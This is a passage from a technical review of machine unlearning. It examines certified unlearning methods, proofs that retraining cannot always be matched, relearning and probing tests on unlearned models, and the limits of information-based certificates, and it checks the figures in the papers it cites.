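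The source of the savings is unclear. In the run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, so every update halves the weights, and it also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each one. Thirty halvings shrink a weight vector of length 20 to a length of about 0.00000002. Accuracy fell almost to zero and then overtook retraining within about one pass through the data. They conclude that the network had kept useful information, but so little of the original can remain that the noise may instead have given training a better starting point than the usual random weights. An experiment that started from noise alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

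The noise levels listed in the paper also appear too low for ε = 1. One MNIST setting uses a single noisy update with C₀ = 0.01, γC₁ = 0.01 and σ = 0.028. Two models can be 0.02 apart after shrinking, and their gradients can add another 0.02. By the exact formula for Gaussian noise, σ = 0.028 over a gap of 0.04 gives an ε of about 6.6 at δ = 0.00001, which makes the factor e^ε about 735. The baseline used much more noise, 0.097, for a gap of only 0.02. This does not affect the theorem, but the guarantee behind the accuracy figures is probably weaker than stated, and the comparison with the baseline favours the new method.

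### Rewinding to a checkpoint

Developers often save copies of a network during training. Mu and Klabjan start unlearning from such a copy, which keeps the weights near the path that retraining would have taken. Their method loads the weights from K steps before the end of training, runs K steps on the retain set alone, and then adds noise once. The model that was first released needs the same noise, because the certificate compares the outputs of the two procedures.

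The proof follows two paths from the same starting weights, one using all the data for the first T − K steps and the other using only the retain set throughout. Removing m of n examples changes each gradient only slightly, so the paths separate slowly at first. But each step can also magnify the gap that already exists. The required noise is proportional to m/n and to

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T − K) − 1) × (1 + ηL)^K

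where η is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose ηL = 0.01, training takes 1,000 steps, and the forget set is 1 per cent of the data. Then h is about 23,000 without rewinding, 22,000 after rewinding halfway, 13,000 after rewinding 900 steps and 2,000 after rewinding 990. A developer has to repeat nearly all of the training before the noise drops much. With convex losses the noise can fall exponentially, because both paths lead to the same lowest point.

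Mu and Klabjan applied the method to hospital records and to the celebrity photographs, removing the data of some individuals, 1 to 2 per cent of the total. The photograph classifier was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. Training it took 4.57 hours, and unlearning with a rewind of 44 per cent took 2.06 hours. They acknowledge that accuracy was reasonable only at very high ε, both for their method and for the other certified methods they tried. They write that at those levels ε serves only to rank settings and has no specific theoretical meaning.

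Langevin methods add noise at every step of both the original training and unlearning. The weights keep moving at random, and their distribution gradually settles into one that depends on the data. Further noisy steps on the retain set shift this distribution towards the one that retraining would produce. The theory requires a smooth loss with a known smoothness constant, and Koloskova and colleagues say this requirement excludes modern neural networks. Mu and Klabjan left the method out of their experiments because its inventors had described their bound for non-convex losses as "not tight enough to be applied in practice".

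### Differential privacy and large forget sets

A developer can also prepare for deletion requests by training with differential privacy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained model then already counts as its own unlearned version, so the developer doesn't need to change it when a request arrives. Old copies are no longer a problem either, because the certificate covers the original weights.

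The cost appears when the forget set is large, because ε grows in proportion to the number of records. At ε = 0.1 per record, removing 100 records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of

(e^0.1)^100 = e^10 ≈ 22,000

An attack that succeeds against 2 per cent of retrained models could then succeed every time against the unlearned model. The guarantee limits only attacks that have a tiny chance of success against a retrained model. For example, an attack with a one-in-a-million chance against a retrained model has a chance of at most 2.2 per cent plus δ against the unlearned one.

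The value of δ grows even faster. Under the rule Koloskova and colleagues use, a per-record δ becomes k × e^(kε) × δ for k records. To keep δ at 0.00001 for all 100 records, the developer would need a per-record δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Lowering ε for each record would reduce the factor of 22,000, but it requires more noise in every training step, including for users who never ask for deletion.

Koloskova and colleagues compared their method with differentially private training on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. They made the task easier for differentially private training by using a forget set of 0.5 per cent of the data instead of 10 per cent, and a looser target of ε = 50 instead of 1. Its accuracy still never exceeded 20 per cent in 50 passes through the data, while their method reached 60 per cent in 32.

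### Public data and the largest certified networks

That experiment also used public data to certify a larger network. Koloskova and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a public image dataset. They replaced the last layer with a three-layer network of about 20,000 weights, trained this part on the private data, and applied noisy unlearning only to it. The frozen layers never depended on the forget set, so the certificate covers the whole network. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85 per cent accuracy in 9 passes, about 10 per cent faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it saved only 2 passes out of 34.

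Public data thus makes it possible to certify a network of 11 million weights while adding noise to only 20,000 of them. The method works only if the frozen part contains none of the material to be forgotten. A company could use it to certify that a medical classifier has forgotten one patient's scans, but not to remove pathogen instructions that a language model learned in pretraining, because those would be in the frozen layers.

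ResNet-18 is also the largest network that these methods have certified as a whole. Zhang and colleagues and Mu and Klabjan both did so, but with values of ε far too high to restrict relearning. Among the results with a stated ε of 1, the largest trainable part had about 20,000 weights.

A developer who no longer has the training data cannot use noisy fine-tuning or rewinding, because both train on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues can compute the gradient for their Newton step from the forget set alone, because the gradients from the forget and retain sets cancel at the minimum of the full loss, but they still need retained examples to estimate the curvature. Differentially private training needs no data at the time of the deletion request.

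### Relearning tests on certified models

If ε and δ were small, a relearning test could reveal little difference between a certified model and the model it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test after removing 1,000 images from each of three classifiers. They trained each model on the forgotten images and counted how many passes it took for its loss to fall to a fixed threshold.

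| Passes needed to relearn | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| Certified Newton step | 24 | 25 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on retain set | 17 | 14 | 7 |
| Gradient ascent | 21 | 17 | 9 |

The certified model came closest to the retrained one on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it took much longer than the retrained model to reach the target loss, while gradient ascent, which has no certificate, matched the retrained model exactly. The choice of target also matters. Zhang and colleagues first used the original model's loss, then chose a lower target to separate the methods because most models had reached the first one within one pass.

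Slow relearning on CIFAR-10 does not show that the certified model had become like a retrained one. The certified model scored 87.8 per cent on the forgotten pictures, close to the original model's 88.0, while the retrained model scored 82.7. The added noise may have made the certified model slower to train. Its certificate does not establish that the two models are similar either, because an ε of 100 or more permits almost any difference between them.

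Hsu and colleagues tested noisy gradient descent, a Langevin method, by removing half of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. They then counted the passes needed to return to within 5 per cent of the original model's loss. Retrained models needed 17.3 on average, while models fine-tuned on the retain set needed 0.2 without noise and 20.7 with it. Noise seems to have removed the fine-tuned models' head start over the retrained ones, although there were only three trials and the noisy models' results varied widely.

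An attack on the outputs still distinguished the noisy models from the retrained ones. It failed to identify 22.5 per cent of the forgotten pictures as training data with retrained models, but only 3.7 per cent with noisy ones. By the closeness inequality, if δ is negligible, then 0.225 ≤ e^ε × 0.037, so ε must be at least about 1.8. The estimate is rough because it rests on three trials, but it shows how an experiment can refute a certificate whose ε is too small.

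Koloskova and colleagues, who aimed for the smallest ε of these studies on neural networks, did not run a relearning test.

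## Proofs that the retrained model cannot always be matched

All the certified methods above need something besides the trained model and the forget set, such as retained data, a saved checkpoint or noise added during training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has none of these. Gradient ascent, NPO and other popular methods can run with only the model and the forget set, but two recent proofs show that such methods cannot always match the retrained model. One proof relies on the order in which a model learned its data, and the other on what training discards.

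### The same data in a different order

Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on refusals of dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied how the order of these stages affects unlearning. Their theorem concerns linear models, whose prediction is a weighted sum of their inputs. One model is trained on dataset A and then dataset B, while another is trained on B and then A. Each stage penalizes moving far from the previous stage's weights, so the two models end up with different weights despite being trained on the same data. Both then go through identical gradient ascent on the same forget set.

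A model with a single weight w shows what happens. If the forgotten example has input 1 and answer y, each step of ascent on the squared error gives

new w = w + 2η(w − y)

where η is the learning rate. The step pushes w away from y in proportion to how far away it already is. Subtracting this equation for one model from the same equation for the other cancels y and leaves

new difference = (1 + 2η) × old difference

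so the gap between the models grows by a fixed percentage at every step. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of weights. They measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their predictions on test inputs. After t steps, once t is large enough,

distance ≥ c × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

The constant c depends on the test inputs and on how much the two models differed before unlearning. The growth constant ρ depends on the learning rate and the forget set. Both are positive. If ρ = 0.01, each step multiplies the lower bound by 1.01², or about 1.02, so it doubles about every 35 steps and grows about a thousandfold in 350.

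The retrained model does not change, and two models that are far apart cannot both be close to it, so after enough steps at most one of them matches it. If a company retrained in its own order, each model would have a different target. But those two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models grows without limit, so at least one model must still end up far from its target.

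The proof covers only gradient ascent run for the same number of steps on both models, and the theorem does not rule out a match after a few steps. Yu and colleagues argue more broadly that the problem affects any method that uses only gradients on the forget set, without information about the training history. They exclude from this claim methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods with more access to the model or data.

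For other methods, and for small numbers of steps, the evidence is experimental. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three datasets in the same order. Then they made the models unlearn the refusals, using identical settings. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell in the 8-billion-weight Llama model. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

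| Position of refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A fall of 2.9 in log-probability divides a probability by about 18, and a fall of 14.9 divides it by about 3 million. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, across five models, unlearning was slowest when the refusal stage had come last. In the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent straight after the refusal stage even made refusal phrases slightly more likely. The effect on mathematics accuracy also varied with the order of the training stages, by more than 20 percentage points in the largest Llama and Qwen models.

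If all four versions of the model were retrained without the refusals, they would go through the same three stages in the same order, so unlearning should bring each of them close to the same retrained model. The unlearned versions differ too much from one another for all of them to be close to it. Yu and colleagues did not train that model, so their experiment does not show which version came closest.

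The order of training also affected how superficial the forgetting was. In a smaller experiment, they taught a Llama model two ways of agreeing to each of 40 unsafe requests, along with a refusal, and then unlearned one of the two. The other wording became less likely than the refusal in only two of the six orders, those in which the model had learned the unlearned wording first.

### What training throws away

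Even two models with identical weights may need different changes to match retraining. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives an example with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. Examples further away don't affect the boundary, so the trained model keeps no trace of them.

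In their version, the learner finds the shortest weight vector w such that label × (w · x) is at least 1 for every example x, where each label is +1 or −1. Suppose two datasets both contain the positive example (0.1, 0), and someone asks to remove it.

| | Other positive example | Negative example | Trained weights | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
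| Dataset 2 | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | (10, 0) | (5, −5) |

In both cases the unlearning method receives the weights (10, 0) and the example (0.1, 0), so it cannot distinguish the two datasets. The correct answers are 10 apart, so any single answer is at least 5 away from one of them. Dividing all the inputs by ten puts the correct answers 100 apart, and shrinking the inputs further increases the error without limit. Part of this error comes only from scale, since a longer weight vector can describe the same boundary, but the two correct boundaries are at right angles at any scale.

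Adding noise helps only if it is strong enough to blur the two answers together. Let u be the probability that noise leaves a retrained model nearer to the wrong answer than to its own. With δ = 0, the definition of certified unlearning lets the unlearned model be nearer to (5, −5) with probability at most e^ε × u when dataset 1 is the true one. By the same reasoning for dataset 2, it can be nearer to (5, 5) with probability at most e^ε × u. It receives the same input in both cases and has to be nearer to one answer or the other, so these limits must add up to at least 1:

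u ≥ 1 / (2e^ε)

For ε = 1, noise would have to put at least 18 per cent of retrained models nearer to the wrong answer. No fixed amount of noise does this for every dataset, because the answers can be arbitrarily far apart. Radić and colleagues prove the general result using Rényi divergence, a related measure of how close two distributions are.

Sometimes the only information missing from the model is a count of training examples. In a simple case, ridge regression predicts for each category the sum of its labels divided by the number of examples plus a constant, here 1. The prediction is 0 both for a category with one label of +1 and one of −1 and for a category with three of each. Retraining after one +1 is removed gives −1/2 for the first category and −1/6 for the second. Storing the number of examples in each category with the model would make it possible to compute both predictions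 exactly.

Other learners would have to store much more. Consider one that keeps only the position of the smallest positive example. If someone deletes that example, the learner needs the next one, and a larger request may expose the one after that. Radić and colleagues prove that supporting nearly exact deletion of up to m examples can require about

m × log₂(N / n) bits

of information about the training data, where n is the number of examples and N the number of possible positions. Ordinary training keeps log₂(N / n) bits. If N / n is 1,024, the ordinary model holds 10 bits, while preparing for 100 deletions takes about 1,000. A model that can forget on request may therefore have to memorize more of its training data, which is awkward if the purpose of deletion is privacy.

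Forget-only unlearning is still possible for some learners despite these results. A learner that stores its whole dataset in the model can retrain, and unlearning can also succeed whenever the model and the forget set together determine the retrained model. Many provable methods rely on extra storage. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) lists checkpoints, large collections of models trained on parts of the data, detailed training statistics and, at the very least, all the remaining data. Radić and colleagues leave open whether the data that large networks memorize anyway could serve as this storage, and they have not calculated their bounds for modern architectures.

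Both proofs limit relative guarantees. Neither rules out an absolute guarantee, which does not require finding the retrained model.

### What a sample of retained data can do

For least-squares regression, a small random sample of the retained data is enough to come close to the retrained model. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, take the Newton step described earlier, computing the gradient from the model's errors on the forget set and using the sample to estimate the curvature H. They prove that no method given the same information can achieve an error that shrinks at a faster rate. They aim to correct the bias that bad data introduced, so they do not prove that the result is indistinguishable from a retrained model.

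This step is zero if the model already fits the forget set perfectly, as large networks often do. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out that such a model may also fit the retained data perfectly, so low loss on that data cannot identify the retrained model. They define the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data and search for it using gradients of the model's outputs rather than gradients of its loss.

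Training on retained data during ascent on the forget set, as gradient difference does, can also make the result worse. Suppose a classifier has a single weight and all its training examples are identical. Removing some of them should not change the weight, because the remaining examples are the same. But ascent on the average forgotten example exactly cancels descent on the average retained one, leaving only the penalty on large weights. With the loss that *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) analyses and a penalty strength of 0.1, the weight falls from about 1.75 to 0, and the classifier can no longer assign a class to any example.

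Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, for a range of forget-set sizes in logistic regression with correlated data, the combined method moves the model away from the retrained one. Stopping early doesn't help, because the model is already worse after the first step than it was before. They also show why low accuracy on a randomly chosen forget set is the wrong goal. With 1,000 random examples, the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new data by at least 5 percentage points is at most 1.3 per cent.

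### The cost of removing pretrained knowledge

Unlearning can also damage abilities that the developer wants to keep. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu et al., 2026) argues that this damage is avoidable for knowledge added by fine-tuning but not, under certain assumptions, for knowledge from pretraining. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning, which restores all the abilities the model had then. The paper counts this as no damage, although it also discards anything else the fine-tuning taught.

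For pretrained knowledge, let γ be how far the model's score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The score on the unwanted knowledge changes by at most K for each unit of distance that the weights move.
- At the starting weights, retained abilities improve by at most g per unit of distance.
- Moving the weights a distance d, in any direction, leaves retained abilities at least μd²/2 below what their initial slope would predict.
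- The possible gain is small enough: g < μγ/(2K).

The weights then have to move at least γ/K, and

loss of retained ability ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − gγ/K

With K = 2 and γ = 1, the weights move at least 0.5. If μ = 0.4 and g = 0.05, a movement of 0.5 causes a loss of at least 0.05 and a gain of at most 0.025, so the net loss is at least 0.025. Larger movements increase this minimum.

The third assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, since it puts a penalty on moving the weights in any direction. It fails if the model is already at its best on the retained abilities (g = 0) and the network allows the kind of rescaling that Rosati and colleagues applied to BERT-Tiny, which moves the weights without changing any output. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and present the bound as conditional.

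Their experiments do suggest that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove than knowledge added by fine-tuning. They used NPO to try to remove real faces and landmarks learned in pretraining, and invented ones added by fine-tuning, from two models that process images and text. Performance on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data but fell much more slowly on the real ones. Deeb and Roger saw a similar contrast between invented birthdays and facts from pretraining.

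In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) give better evidence that shared structure causes the damage. They trained six language models with 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia text. They let biology articles update only a small part of the network for a share of the training steps that ranged from none to all across the six models. This separated the models' representations of biology from those of other subjects to different degrees. They then unlearned biology from all six. Under two of three unlearning methods, the models with the most separation lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the model with the least, for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller and the error ranges overlapped. The damage from unlearning therefore depends partly on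 how the model was trained, as well as on what the developer wants to remove.

### Not knowing which documents to remove

All these proofs assume the forget set is known. To study requests that come without such a list, Jha and colleagues built a benchmark called CleanSlate, with 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of a single training corpus. Besides lyrics pages, the song's words appear online in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. Some relevant text may even be older than the work. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd matched a corpus compiled before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

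Jha and colleagues chose 50 works to suppress in each model they tested. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.1 per cent to the exact next 100. They built some forget sets by searching a training corpus for matching text, and others directly from the test passages, though no real developer would know those passages. The table gives the average reduction in extractable passages for three models. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a version of its own outputs in which the unwanted tokens have lower scores.

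| Forget set | Method | Reduction in requested works (%) | Reduction in other works (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 |
| Text search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 |
| Text search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 |

The same search results gave almost no suppression with SimNPO and nearly complete suppression with UNDIAL, so weak suppression does not prove that the search failed. But whenever a method suppressed most of the requested passages, it also suppressed most of the passages from songs and books that nobody had asked to remove. Giving the method the exact test passages did not prevent this.

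If a search finds only 100 of the 147 documents, a certificate covers untraining those 100, and the model may still reproduce the song from the other 47. Finding every copy might not be enough either. Jha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models completed passages word for word even after researchers had removed every exact match of those passages from the training data.

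## Proofs about remaining information and nearby weights

A developer who cannot match the retrained model can still try to prove a bound on how much information about the forgotten facts remains in the unlearned model's internal numbers, or on how well that model can perform after its weights move a short distance. Researchers have proved theorems of both kinds, but none of them limits what fine-tuning can recover.

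### Information in outputs and hidden states

A language model computes a representation of the text so far, called the hidden state, and its final layer turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives separate bounds on how much information about a sensitive fact the hidden state and the output contain.

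They consider one direction in the space of hidden states. A hidden state's position along it is the sum of a part μ, which depends on the fact, and random noise with variance τ². The final layer may hardly respond to this direction, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let d measure how far a unit step along the direction is from changing all scores equally. Under their assumptions,

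information in the output ≤ d² × variance of μ

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ ln(1 + N / τ²)

where N measures the spread of μ and equals its variance if μ follows a bell curve. If the variance is 1, τ² is 0.01 and d is 0.1, the output carries at most 0.01 nats and the hidden state at least 2.3. An unlearning method that changes only the final layer can bring d to zero and leave the 2.3 nats in place.

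The theorem fits real models poorly. If a fact has finitely many possible values, such as a year of birth, N is zero and so is the lower bound. The theorem also requires noise that is independent of the text, but in an ordinary language model the text determines the hidden state exactly. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the information in the output given the text, and an output computed from the text cannot contain more information than the text does. Their measure is therefore zero even for a model that always answers correctly.

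A simpler example proves the same separation. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 or −1 depending on the fact, and the final layer multiplies it by 0. No output depends on the fact, but anyone with the weights can attach a new final layer that uses the number.

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such leftovers by training a new final layer, called a probe, on the hidden states of each layer. They trained each probe on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. When asked what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe on one of its intermediate layers gave the correct year, 2005. Multiple-choice tests missed some of this leakage. On the WMDP biology questions, the RMU model scored 31.2 per cent and the NPO model 42.5 per cent, which made RMU look better at unlearning, but probes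 that wrote free answers recovered more from the RMU model.

The size of the leak is uncertain. TOFU's 400 questions cover only 20 invented authors, so a probe could learn something about the test answers from its training questions. A retrained model would show how much, but the main comparisons do not include one.

They then trained models to defeat the probes with Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which penalizes a model when a well-trained probe can predict forget-set text from its hidden states. This slowed relearning on a benchmark of news articles. PARS and NPO both cut a score for verbatim recall from 56.3 to below 1, but after fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, the score rose to 41.5 for NPO and 26.8 for PARS. SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, reached 41.3, so PARS ended 35 per cent lower (the paper's text gives 61 per cent, which does not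 match its table). On TOFU, PARS began with a lower score than NPO but had no advantage after fine-tuning, when both ended at 20.4.

### One-point contraction

In *OPC*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) try to remove the information from an image classifier's representations. Their method, one-point contraction, trains the classifier on the retain set while shrinking its class scores for every forgotten picture towards zero. In their August 2026 revision, *One-Point Contraction*, they claim that this produces forgetting in the outputs and erasure in the representations at the same time.

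They prove that small scores force uncertain answers. If the list of scores, treated as a vector, has length r and there are C classes, the most confident possible answer has probability

e^k / (e^k + C − 1), with k = r × √(C / (C − 1))

With ten classes, this is 24 per cent for r = 1 and 11 per cent for r = 0.1, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

An uncertain answer can still carry information. Suppose the score vector for every bird picture points slightly towards "bird", with a length of 0.1. The classifier gives "bird" a probability of only 11 per cent, but it ranks "bird" first every time, and multiplying the scores by 100 would raise that probability to almost 100 per cent. The information disappears completely only if all the forgotten pictures produce exactly the same representation. Training only approaches that point, and the theorem doesn't limit how much information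 remains before then, so the evidence for erasure comes from experiments.

In the main experiment, Jung and colleagues removed three of the ten classes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used a small set of held-out pictures to find a linear map from the unlearned network's features to the original network's features, and fed the mapped features to the original last layer. Finding the map took about six seconds. According to the revised paper, this restored accuracy on the forgotten classes to within 5 to 15 per cent of the original for 14 existing unlearning methods. For one-point contraction, the first version reports a recovered accuracy of about 30 per cent, which it calls chance level, although guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent.

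Standard tests would not have shown the difference between these methods. Jung and colleagues replaced only the original network's last layer with one computed from a formula, without training, and accuracy on the forgotten classes fell to 0.4 per cent while accuracy on the retained classes stayed at 99.6 per cent. *Erase at the Core* (2026) likewise describes most unlearning methods as changing mainly the final classifier. But the linear map also partly restored the forgotten classes in a retrained network, so successful recovery alone does not show that knowledge of those classes survived.

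One-point contraction changes a network's features for the forgotten classes more than retraining does. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity to the original features was 0.10 after one-point contraction and 0.54 after retraining. The revised paper defends this as a deliberate choice to prioritize forgetting over imitating a retrained model.

That choice can reveal which examples were in the forget set. Jung and colleagues also removed a random tenth of the training pictures from a classifier of house numbers. The retrained network still recognized 92.9 per cent of the removed pictures, but the contracted network recognized only 7.5 per cent of them, compared with 92.6 per cent of new pictures. Someone who guessed that every misclassified picture was in the forget set would therefore catch 92.5 per cent of the forgotten pictures and wrongly flag 7.4 per cent of new ones. The effect was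 much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the contracted network recognized 84.2 per cent of the forgotten pictures and the retrained network recognized 90.8 per cent.

The revised paper also reports that one-point contraction resists relearning and that the gradient on forgotten pictures shrinks along with their features. A small gradient slows fine-tuning at a given learning rate, but an attacker can raise the rate.

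### Zero information and recovery in one step

Rosati and colleagues use the two-weight network a × b × x to show a limit on any certificate based only on mutual information. Such a certificate must guarantee the same minimum number of steps to recovery for all models with the same amount of mutual information, so that minimum cannot exceed the number of steps the fastest of them needs.

The two-weight network contains no information about its target when its weights are (0, 1) or (0, 0). It learns the target in one gradient step from (0, 1), but gradient descent never changes the weights from (0, 0). Both settings also make the squared output zero, which is a natural goal for an unlearning method. A certificate based on zero remaining information therefore cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one gradient step.

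The network at (0, 1) learns quickly because its second weight is still in place. Larger networks can do the same if unlearning clears one layer but leaves useful features in the layers below. Rosati and colleagues tested this with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They froze the model and attached a classifier for four kinds of news story. They then set one matrix in the classifier to zero, which made its representation identical for every story and so left it with zero information. Then they trained only that matrix.

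Before training, they multiplied the matrix's inputs by a scale s. This did not change the released outputs, because the matrix was zero. The table shows the median number of steps until validation accuracy reached 70 per cent and the accuracy on new stories after 500 steps.

| Scale s | Steps to 70 per cent | Accuracy after 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85.3 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 84.3 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 80.0 |
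| 0.02 | 306 | 83.1 |
| 0.01 | over 500 | 31.4 |

The slow recoveries reflect a smaller effective learning rate, not real resistance. Training at scale s with learning rate 0.1 is equivalent to training at scale 1 with learning rate 0.1 × s². At s = 0.02, an attacker who multiplies the learning rate by 2,500 recovers the classifier as quickly as at scale 1. The same effect may explain some of the reported resistance of one-point contraction, and a relearning test with much higher learning rates could show whether it does.

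Information can also remain in a network without making fine-tuning faster. Rosati and colleagues analyse a single weight that starts at 0 and trains for one step on a secret label, +1 or −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight becomes +0.1 or −0.1. Nine more steps on examples labelled 0 shrink it to about 0.039 in size, but its sign still reveals the label with certainty. Fine-tuning on the label at the same learning rate then takes 22 steps to bring the weight within 0.1 of the label, the same number as from a weight of 0. A relearning test that counted steps would therefore show no head start.

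They also give a condition under which recovery must be fast. The condition is that, throughout fine-tuning, the squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the loss still to be removed. If the loss is also smooth enough for the learning rate η, each step removes at least a fraction ηm of that loss. With ηm = 0.1, 22 steps cut it by at least a factor of ten. This result guarantees the attacker a minimum rate of progress, whereas a certificate of resistance would need an upper bound on how much any step could reduce the loss.

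### How rescaling changes the speed of learning

A reparameterization can make a network learn faster without adding any information. The rescalings discussed here don't change the outputs or the hidden states that Rosati and colleagues examined, so both contain the same information as before. The weights contain no more information about the training data either, because anyone can reverse the change.

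The slopes do change. Suppose the two-weight network has a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, so that it outputs 0.01x. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 gives a = 1 and b = 0.01, with the same output. One gradient step with learning rate 0.5 changes the first version's output to 0.022x and the second's to 0.51x, because the slope for b is proportional to a, which is ten times larger in the second version.

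For ordinary gradient descent, dividing a group of weights by 32 has the same effect as multiplying their learning rate by 32², or 1,024. Multiplying the partner group by 32 reduces its effective learning rate by the same factor. This rescaling cut the scrubbed BERT-Tiny's recovery from 280 steps to 25.

In that experiment, Rosati and colleagues first taught the model to sort news into four topics. They then scrubbed out two of them, world news and business, by pushing the representations of those stories towards those of randomly chosen sports and technology stories. They estimated the remaining information by training a simple decoder to tell the two scrubbed topics apart. If the decoder could do this perfectly, the estimate would be 0.69 nats.

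| BERT-Tiny | Accuracy on scrubbed topics (%) | Estimated information (nats) | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught all four topics | 91.7 | 0.457 | 0 |
| Scrubbed | 53.4 | 0.115 | 252 |
| Never taught the topics | about 50 | not reported | 75 |
| Random weights | 50.0 | 0.140 | over 1,000 |

The scrubbed model and the model with random weights carried similar amounts of information, but the random one took at least four times as long to learn. The information estimates cover only one type of decoder, and a better decoder might extract more. The 75 steps are also an imperfect comparison, because the never-taught model got only 34.1 per cent of the sports and technology stories right, against 96.3 per cent for the scrubbed model. The two therefore differed in more than their knowledge of the scrubbed topics.

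In the single pair of runs that tested rescaling, both versions did best at the highest learning rate tried, so a higher rate might have changed the gap between them. A second experiment gave a similar but smaller effect. Rosati and colleagues made six rescaled copies of Pythia-14M with identical outputs and trained each to memorize the same 128 random associations, which took between 865 and 1,825 steps depending on the copy.

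Rosati and colleagues argue that the amount of information cannot provide the guarantee without further assumptions about how an attack proceeds, such as those behind methods that deliberately slow training. They limit this conclusion to certification. Removing information can still slow an attack by raising the loss from which it starts or by changing the slopes, and they report that the same rescaling also affects how fast models trained on filtered data learn what the filter removed.

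### Random changes to the weights

Zhang, Wang and colleagues base their bound for nearby weights on a theorem from *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*. In that paper, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) wanted to limit what a classifier could learn from deliberately altered pictures.

The certification procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and measures the resulting network's accuracy on the data in question. It repeats this, for example 1,000 times, to find out how accurate such noisy networks are. Now suppose someone moves the original weights by a distance of at most η, in any direction, and then adds fresh noise. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least q, the new network's accuracy is no higher than this percentile of the original noisy networks:

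Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

For the median, q = 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(q) = 0, so if η = σ, the percentile is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. Suppose 84 per cent of the noisy networks around the released weights have an accuracy of 15 per cent or less. If the weights move by one noise width, σ, at least half of the noisy networks around the new weights must still have an accuracy of 15 per cent or less. Shifting a bell curve by one standard deviation can raise the share in any region from 16 per cent to at most 50 per cent.

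| Move, in noise widths | Percentile for q = 0.5 | Percentile for q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 96.3 |
| 1 | 84 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 99.95 |

The number of samples limits the distance the procedure can certify. With 1,000 samples and 99 per cent confidence, it cannot bound a percentile above about 99.5. For q = 0.9, it can therefore certify moves of up to about 1.3 noise widths. Certifying larger moves takes many more samples or wider noise.

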